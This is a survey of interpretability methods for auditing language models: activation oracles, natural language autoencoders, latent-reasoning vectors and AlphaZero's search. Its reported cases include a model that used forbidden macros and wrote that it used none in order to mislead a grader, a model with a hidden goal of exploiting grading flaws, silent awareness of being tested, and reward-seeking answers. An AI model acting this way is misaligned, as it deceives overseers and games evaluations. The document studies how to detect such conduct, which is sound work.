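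The main tests used models that concealed information. In one, based on the party game Taboo, researchers had trained 20 copies of a small model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with this kind of extra training. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, its lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that didn't look inside the model did better than the oracle.

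Another test used models that had learned facts about fictional people, such as their favourite food. The prompt gave only a name, so the oracle couldn't find the food by reconstructing the prompt. It was right about 14% of the time for models with public weights and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Untrained copies of the public models, used as in Patchscopes, were right about 5% of the time.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

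An oracle needs a question, and an inspector may not know what to ask. Its training also needs examples with known answers, and nobody knows everything that an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems with two models that they train together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

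‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the description and R turns the description back into a vector. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) therefore resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the list of features.

The quality measure for the descriptions is the fraction of variance in the activations that they explain. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1, and rebuilding activations from their descriptions gives an error of 0.3, the descriptions explain 0.7 of the variance. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

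This objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments that started from plain copies of the model, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This stage alone reached 0.3 to 0.4. It also gave the descriptions their style, and perhaps some of Claude's assumptions about how language models think. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from that style.

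Anthropic has used NLAs to examine models before release. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had used none. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Researchers using an oracle would probably not have known what question to ask to find this problem.

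Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a more controlled test on the model with a hidden goal from the previous section, which exploits known flaws in its grading system. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, while agents with other tools succeeded in less than 3%. The NLA's own training data contained no mention of the grading flaws either, so the agents weren't simply searching for a document that revealed the motive.

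These agents still failed at least 85% of the time, and the NLA didn't help them find significantly more of the odd habits. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA for a layer near the middle of the network referred to the grading system, while the output of one for a layer two-thirds of the way up referred only to particular habits.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Companies test models in invented situations, and a good result means less if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 when the model had not written it down. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each. They counted a response if another model judged that at least one of its 50 descriptions showed awareness of an evaluation.

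Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% in real claude.ai conversations that users had let Anthropic train on. It was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

The 26% depends heavily on the rule that one description is enough to flag a response. If the 50 descriptions were independent, a rate of about 0.6% per description would flag 26% of responses. The comparison with real use is more informative, because the same rule applied to both. But ordinary chats differ from a coding benchmark in many ways. In a closer comparison, with Anthropic's own staff using Claude to write code, the grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

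The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and the measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all of them. It rose when they pushed the model's activations toward a direction for "being tested" and fell when they pushed them away from it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they doubt that it has to be a belief. An activation that represented only the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to all these changes in the same way. One description that was counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which fits their reading at least as well. To find out whether test results will hold in real use, an inspector should therefore also check whether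 the model's behaviour changes with the realism of the prompt.

The measure also misses cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The measure sampled only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to where the model wrote its suspicion didn't mention that suspicion.

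### Fluent with or without evidence

A language model can write a confident paragraph about an activation even when it finds nothing there, whereas a probe that finds nothing gives a probability near 50%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, while the model was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

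Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes. But they found these patterns in claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript. Nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

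Activation oracles have similar problems. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Arya Jakkli and colleagues judged 49% of one oracle's answers too vague or generic to be useful. When they asked it to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept giving 10 and 12, even when the true answer was 138 or -8369.

They also tested whether the oracle was reading the model's state or only recovering nearby words, which it had been trained to do. They gave a model maths problems, some of which lacked necessary information. From its replies, they picked 54 short segments, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur with either kind of problem. For 53 of the 54, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing, regardless of which problem the activations came from. The activations at those few words may not have contained the difference, but then the oracle's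 answers should have been uncertain. Instead, it reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

The same oracle sometimes detected what a reader couldn't. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly toward the idea of a pirate, the text barely changed and another language model flagged nothing odd in it, but the oracle detected the push.

Some of the guessing may come from the training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the activations in the older question-and-answer examples often don't contain the answer in any accessible form. Training an oracle to answer these questions anyway teaches it to guess.

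### Agreement across samples

An inspector could ask the oracle to state its confidence in an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this and four other ways to estimate confidence, using 6,000 questions from the secret-word game for each of four oracles. The stated confidence was useless. One oracle gave its confidence as 100% almost every time, though it was right on only 22% of the questions.

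Asking the same question 20 times, with some randomness, worked much better. If 15 of the 20 answers are "blue", the confidence is 75%. Giving the oracle the 20 candidate words and comparing the probability it assigned to each worked best. The table shows how often the oracles were right and how well each confidence measure separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

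| Model | Right when writing freely | Right when choosing from 20 words | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, scored list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Oracles evidently extract more information from the activations than they write down. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. Instead, the oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password", often repeating a word from the question.

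Scoring a list of possible answers helps only an inspector who already knows what the answers might be, which someone looking for an unknown goal does not. Checking whether the oracle repeats the same answer requires no list, but it catches only guesses that vary. An oracle that answers 12 to every arithmetic problem would pass this check, even though most of its answers would be wrong.

### Planted secrets and blind spots

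The secret-word game is useful because the researchers know the answer and the model never writes it. An inspector can test a translator the same way before relying on it, by training a copy of the model to hide a known fact and checking whether the translator finds it.

NLAs pass this test some of the time. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them, without further training, to 12 models that were hiding a word. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions, so an inspector who read only one description would usually miss it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the word-hiding model and used the NLA to describe the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models.

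Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle did worse after training on the model it would inspect. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", in a word game, and then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. In the clearest case, where the copies had trained only on the game and gave helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

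Each oracle's blind spot was limited to the word present throughout its training, which it had learned not to output. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as hidden words, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. The hidden word still reached the oracle, since probes could read it from the oracle's own activations. Undoing the oracle's extra training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability.

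This result is worrying because an audit should find a concern that runs through all of a model's activations. The effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret, and all the experiments used one small model. The effect also isn't inevitable, since Anthropic's NLA for the model with the hidden goal started as a copy of that model and still described the goal. But an inspector can't assume that something missing from a translator's output is also missing from the activations, so an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model is worth trying as well.

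A planted word is also much simpler than a real hidden motive. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a more realistic case, a model built to recognise tests without saying so. The researchers ask an oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then ask again with the two options swapped, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last.

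### What a good reconstruction proves

NLAs have a check that oracles lack, because the reconstructor can't rebuild an activation from a description that leaves out too much. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. Suppose the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from any description that identifies Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would then work equally well, but only the first gives any hint of how the model arrived at Texas. A false account of what the activation does could also score well if its wording happened to produce the right vector.

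A description can also score well by quoting the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an NLA for Qwen3-8B that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens and explained about 0.8 of the variance. On average, its descriptions copied 11 tokens in a row from the text. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, so much of a high score can come from words the inspector already has.

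The verbaliser might also learn to encode information in ways that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, much as Lanham and colleagues reworded chains of thought. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

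For this reason, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses each claim in a description separately. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made them vague. The judge could also check claims only against the text and its likely continuations. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, which an inspector most needs to check.

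More of the usual training doesn't reliably help either. All the abilities that Bazzani and Mossing measured improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem, although the reconstructions kept getting better.

### Editing a description and rerunning the model

The best way to confirm a description is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. An NLA makes this fairly easy. In the rabbit rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the end of the first line. About half the time, the model ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead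 of "rabbit".

That edit contained "mouse", the word the researchers wanted the model to write, so it might have worked just by making that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. However, the setup is fragile and didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

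Šekrst and Geld concede that this connects the activation to the choice, but they say it leaves open whether the activation was a belief about rewards or something more like a copy of the instructions. That distinction won't matter for many audits, as long as the inspector can predict what the model will do.

NLAs have so far been poor at such predictions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's answer. NLAs and several other activation-based methods added nothing to what the transcript alone revealed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood similarly found that NLAs can mention an influence on a model but don't report whether it changed the outcome. The activations may not contain that information, since a network can compute its answer without computing what it would have said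 otherwise.

### Compared with a chain of thought

Šekrst and Geld think NLAs bring back the problem they were meant to solve. Training rewards a chain of thought for leading to the right answer and an NLA's description for leading to the right vector. Neither reward depends on whether the text accurately describes the model's reasoning.

A verbaliser's description of activations is in one respect weaker evidence than the model's written reasoning, because the model never reads it. When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", it reads those words on every later pass, and on a long enough task it can't do without them. The verbaliser's sentences can be wrong or missing without any effect on the answer, so the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the model's written text is no reason to trust them.

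Still, a translator can find things that the model left out of its text, as it did with the grader and the macro. Bazzani and Mossing tested this advantage by asking Qwen3-8B about an author's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone. Before crediting a translator with a discovery, an inspector should check whether a stronger model could have made it by reading the transcript.

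Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. At about 500 tokens per description, covering a 10,000-token response at a single layer means generating 5 million tokens. Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens reduces this total. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging also made invented facts easier to detect, because the signs of invention were spread over the whole passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because those showed up mainly at the start of the reply.

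So the faithfulness problem moves to a second model, but that model is easier to test. An inspector can plant a secret for it to find, ask it the same question 20 times, or feed it activations from a different conversation and see whether its answer changes. If a description holds up under such tests, that is a good reason to run an experiment on the original model. The absence of anything suspicious in a description is much weaker evidence, as the leaf oracle showed.

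## Reading models trained to reason in vectors

A latent reasoning model works through a problem step by step, but it feeds each step back into itself as a vector instead of writing it in words. These models are a good test of how hard vectors are to read, because researchers know where the steps are and, for simple arithmetic, what they should contain. Researchers usually know neither when they inspect an ordinary model that answers immediately.

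### How Coconut and CODI work

An ordinary model uses its last-layer activation to choose a token, then takes that token's vector as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that uses the activation itself as the next input, without choosing a token. On the Dallas question, a vector would replace "Dallas is in Texas". A marker after the question switches the model into this mode. Another switches it back to words after a fixed number of vectors, six in most of the experiments below.

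Coconut's training starts from written solutions. If a solution has three steps, the model first learns to write all three. Vectors then replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other two and the answer. The remaining steps are replaced in the same way until the model writes only the answer. The training doesn't require a vector to mean the same as the step it replaced, only to help the model predict the text that follows.

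Hao and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. Coconut got 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for a model that wrote out its steps and 16.5% for one that answered immediately. Coconut got 14.4% when it was trained without gradually replacing the written steps.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model in two roles. As the teacher, the model writes out the steps before answering, and as the student it produces six vectors instead. In both roles the answer follows the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's activations at the colon toward the teacher's in every layer. The teacher's text leaves out the last step, because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from it and the student would learn little about the reasoning. With GPT-2, CODI got 43.7% of the GSM8k problems right, almost as many as a model that wrote out its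 steps.

### Whether the model needs its vectors

Interpreting a vector has little point if the model doesn't use it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B use their vectors by inserting the end marker early, after zero to five vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it. On arithmetic, every model needed at least some of its vectors.

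A well-known claim about Coconut is that one vector can represent several possible paths at once, as in a breadth-first search. Hao and colleagues based it on ProsQA, one of the puzzle sets, which gives statements such as "every wumpus is a zhorpus" and asks which category someone belongs to. When they made the model continue in words after one vector, it spread its probability over several categories, and after two vectors the probability was more concentrated. Coconut got 97.0% of these puzzles right and the model with written steps got 77.5%. But a model with the same gradual training and no vectors got 95.5%, so the vectors can explain very little of the difference.

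Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the leading category after the first vector was already the model's final answer, which suggests that the model decided early rather than searching. They cite work by Rizvi-Martel and others that found this kind of search in models trained from scratch to reason in vectors, but not in models adapted from ordinary language models.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the vectors from several GPT-2 models. They also tested a model with fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors, so no step's result could become the next input. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

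| Model | ProsQA, complete | ProsQA, vectors removed | Arithmetic, complete | Arithmetic, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut depends on its vectors for arithmetic. The version with mixed stages did better without them, possibly because its training kept returning to stages where the model writes out its steps.

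A model that relies on its vectors might have managed without them if it had been trained to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, write out their steps or use vectors, depending on a marker in the prompt. On arithmetic, accuracy with vectors ranged from 2.4 percentage points lower to 5.9 points higher than with immediate answers. Shen and colleagues had reported a gain of 24.7 points for Llama, but their comparison model had not been trained on written solutions. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from training on solutions.

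Vectors that a model can do without may still influence its answers, so a test that removes them can miss their influence. Aswal and colleagues found the few directions in each vector to which the model's error was most sensitive. Strongly amplifying these directions changed Coconut's answers on ProsQA much more often than amplifying random ones, even though removing the vectors had made almost no difference.

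### Two numbers in six vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on the clearest case of someone reading these vectors, an earlier experiment with a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. The experiment used three-step problems. For example, a club might have 4 members, recruit 2 more, and then have each member bring in 3 friends. The steps are 4 + 2 = 6, 6 × 3 = 18 and 6 + 18 = 24.

The experimenters used the logit lens to read the vectors through the model's output layer. It gave the first intermediate value (here 6) at the third vector and the second (here 18) at the fifth. Most of its output at the other vectors had low probability and no obvious meaning. The final answer didn't appear at any vector, because the written solutions used in training left out the last step.

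The two values showed up even when the model answered wrongly, so the experimenters used activation patching to check whether the model relied on them. They replaced a vector with an average of the vectors at the same position in other problems. At the third and fifth positions, accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate value and fell if they had a different one. At the other positions, neither replacement affected accuracy. If the fifth vector stood for 21 instead of 18, the model should answer 6 + 21 = 27, even though the answer to the question was still 24. Such replacements produced the predicted answer much more often than random vectors did, but still not very often.

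In another test, the experimenters obscured the numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same two intermediate values worked equally well, so the vectors contributed mostly those two values to the answer. The rest of the normal accuracy must depend on information that the model takes directly from the question.

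This is much better evidence than a readable number alone, but another model may keep its values somewhere else. Goyal and others reported that a CODI version of GPT-2 alternates between storing numbers and calculating with them, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not find this pattern in Coconut.

### Recovering a whole solution

Finding two numbers is easier than recovering a complete line of reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten words that the output layer scored highest for each vector for a full correct solution, working backwards from the answer. One problem asked how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut's vectors, the search found 30, then 40, then 70.

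When the models answered correctly, this search found a correct solution in 65% to 93% of problems, depending on the model. With ten words per vector, the search could match a solution by chance, so the researchers also searched for solutions taken from other problems. Even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time.

The search could use numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. Without the numbers from the question, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. Their vectors mostly showed the results of steps, and the researchers had to infer which numbers each step had used. Operations such as multiplication rarely showed up.

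An inspector often has no correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that guesses each step and then tests the guess. If a vector decodes to 30 and the question contains the numbers 10 and 3, the method guesses that the step was 10 × 3. It then changes the 3 crosswords in the question to 4, runs the model again and checks whether the same vector now decodes to 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

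The method did much worse on wrong answers, by up to 62 points. A missing solution could therefore be a sign that an answer is unreliable, but it also means the method is least useful for wrong answers, which most need explaining. Results for Coconut were also up to 49 points lower with Llama than with the smaller GPT-2. The test covered only 460 of the 1,319 problems, because every number in a problem had to be different and fit into a single token.

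The readable numbers may also leave out information the model needs. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out just the intermediate results they had decoded from CODI's vectors, with or without the operations. It solved 34% to 36% of problems, compared with CODI's 43.7%. The gap may instead come from some other benefit of CODI's training.

Aswal and colleagues also warn that decoding a correct intermediate value doesn't show that the model reasoned through a chain of vectors, or that the answer depended on that value. The model with fixed tokens never fed its last-layer activation back in as the next input, yet it produced correct intermediate values at those tokens more often than CODI did at its vectors. It also showed the familiar sign of search on ProsQA. The decoded value may well be there, since an ordinary transformer can calculate 30 at a fixed token and use it at later tokens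 through attention. Aswal and colleagues recommend treating vectors as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and testing their effect on the answer before trying to read them.

### When the steps disappear

Most of these arithmetic problems are short. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) gave a small three-layer CODI model longer ones whose steps have to be done in order. At each step, the model multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. If the running number starts at 7, the inputs 9 and 3 change it to 14 and then 43.

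On two-step problems, the middle value (14) was readable in all six vectors. The last input (3) went directly from the question to the position where the model answers. Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong second input and restored vectors from a correct run, one at a time. Restoring the first vector repaired about 80% of the answers, and restoring the second repaired about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring the later vectors repaired none, though the middle value was just as readable in them.

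On three-step problems, both intermediate values were present. On problems with four to 31 steps, only the last one or two were present. The others were still missing when the model was given up to 20 vectors instead of six.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier information the model can discard and still solve the problem. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so most differences between earlier values disappear. About 59% of possible inputs erase some information in this way. The chance that five steps in a row lose nothing is about 1%, so a model can often get the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest. With 41 in place of 50, no step loses information, because 41 is prime. The model's accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

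The model therefore worked step by step on short problems. On long ones, it used a shortcut when the problem allowed one and mostly failed otherwise. An inspector who had tested only two-step problems would have misjudged how it handled longer ones.

*When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) makes a more sweeping claim, that 81.6% of a model's correct answers came from inconsistent internal reasoning, but it is weak evidence about unwritten reasoning of any kind. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an ordinary language model not trained to reason in vectors, on 500 school maths problems. The 81.6% figure rests on a score devised for the paper, part of which is hard to defend because it counts a "reasoning hop" wherever the change in activation size between layers is among the largest quarter. The average was therefore exactly seven hops in every comparison, whether or not the model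 wrote out its steps. The paper also reports in one place that the score is higher for correct answers and in another that it correlates negatively with correctness.

### Looped models

Coconut and CODI produce a separate vector for each step, but a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times per token, keeps updating the same vector. It therefore has no sequence of vectors to compare with the steps of a solution. Lu and others, cited by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, adapted the logit lens to the looped model built by Geiping and colleagues and found neither a gradual refinement of the answer nor anything resembling a written chain of thought.

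Other researchers have found more regularity. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the activations of many looped models settle into a cycle that repeats in every round. Each round goes through the same stages as the full stack of layers in a comparable ordinary model. This should help an inspector, because knowledge about ordinary models may apply to each round. Models that didn't settle into such a cycle behaved less predictably when run for more rounds than in training.

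Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that the looped layers of two models hold content the models could put into words. Their method estimates how later layers will transform an activation. One of the models, Ouro-2.6B, runs 48 layers four times and rebuilds the content in every round, so anyone who wants to delete or change it has to do so in all the remaining rounds. An inspector who patched only one round could easily conclude that the content didn't matter, as can happen with backup components in ordinary models.

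The same layers might also do different work in different rounds. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) investigates whether the vector entering a round determines what those layers compute next. If it does, an inspector would need to check a feature's label separately for each round. There can be many rounds. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026), accuracy on hard puzzles kept rising until about 64 rounds, and later rounds continued to matter for longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones. Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run tests like these on Astra.

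### What may not carry over to larger models

These results suggest that vectors are not inherently unreadable. Using a simple lens and some patching, researchers found the intermediate values of short arithmetic problems and showed that at least one model used them. But the models were tiny by current standards. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the largest model in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which extends Coconut and CODI to a larger model, has 4 billion. Most of the models also learned only one kind of task and used six vectors. A reasoning model that now writes thousands of tokens might need far more vectors.

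How these models learned may matter more than their size. Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, which probably encouraged them to store the same intermediate numbers a person would write down. Liang and Pan have some direct evidence. The readable values disappeared when they removed both the training on written steps and the matching of activations, but remained when they removed only the matching. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their methods may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining.

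For now, developers have a practical reason to keep training models on written solutions. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified transformer that the training signal fades quickly when a model has to combine many inputs without guidance on the intermediate steps. If an answer depends on two inputs jointly, doubling the length of the context requires about 4 times as much training data. If it depends on four, it requires about 64 times as much. Coconut's poor result without gradual training fits this. But the reason is only about training efficiency, and developers who found a more efficient way to train without written solutions could lose the ability to read the model's reasoning.

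The hardest part of applying this work to other kinds of reasoning is knowing what to look for. In the crossword problem, the researchers knew that 30 and 40 should appear, and that 30 should become 40 if there were 4 crosswords. Suppose a model is deciding whether to report a mistake in its own work. Its vectors might represent something like "the reviewer probably won't check this", which has no single word for the logit lens to find and no equation to predict how it should change. An inspector would have to rely on methods such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which can produce a fluent description even when the vector doesn't support it.

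## Pairing an intuitive proposer with an explicit checker

An inspector can sometimes check a model's answer without knowing how the model reached it. If a model multiplies two four-digit numbers without writing anything down, anyone with a calculator can check the product. This is an output audit, which checks whether the answer is right. Finding out why the model gave that answer requires a process audit. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an output audit would confirm that Austin is correct, but it wouldn't show whether the model had identified Texas first.

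In some AI systems, a network proposes moves, programs or proofs, and a separate process with explicit rules searches through them, runs them or verifies them. The comparison with intuition and analysis fits these systems better than it fits a chain of thought, because the two parts are different programs. How much easier these systems are to audit depends on which of the network's outputs the explicit part uses without checking.

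### A readable tree with unreadable scores

AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Both combine neural networks with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves. As McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and a score for the expected result of the game. The search then repeats three steps:

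1. It starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree, preferring those that have scored well and those that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network there and adds the position to the tree.
3. It uses the new score to update the average for every move that led there.

In that study's training games, the search did this 800 times before each move, then normally played the move it had tried most often.

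Suppose the search is choosing between a knight sacrifice and a quiet rook move. After 800 rounds, it has tried the sacrifice 610 times, with an average score of 0.4 (1 is a win and -1 a loss), and the rook move 150 times, with an average of 0.1. An inspector can replay the line that the search explored most on a board. The opponent takes the knight, White gives check, the king moves away, and the network scores the resulting position 0.6. These numbers determined the choice, which an inspector can't assume about the steps in a chain of thought.

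The tree doesn't show why the network produced the 0.6, though, which came from a single pass through 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. And if the network gives a move a probability of 0.1%, the search may never try it, so the inspector sees that the move is missing but not why.

McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search to capture the "intuitive" side of chess. They trained linear probes to read human chess concepts from each layer, using positions from 100,000 games. Some of the concepts, such as king safety, came from the scoring formula programmers wrote for Stockfish 8, another chess program. After ten layers, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, although AlphaZero had never trained on a human game. So the unreadable scores seem to draw partly on information that chess players have names for. But McGrath and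 colleagues stress that their probes show only correlation. The probes also could not read a few concepts, mostly about pawns.

In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish plays out exchanges of pieces before it scores a position, so its formula doesn't have to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture itself.

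The tree can still be a useful explanation for an expert. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts had no names, so the researchers illustrated them with puzzles and showed the grandmasters parts of the search tree.

### Search inside the network

AlphaZero's network also does some searching itself. The probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and they were more accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead before the tree search begins.

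Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported stronger evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, without the engine's tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess with one forward pass per move.

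The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela could solve and a weaker version couldn't. They looked for signs of the solution's third move, which the player makes after the opponent's reply. They used activation patching, replacing Leela's activations on one square at a time with those from a copy of the position that differed in one detail, such as an extra piece. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had altered to make the copy, reduced the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

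One attention head often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

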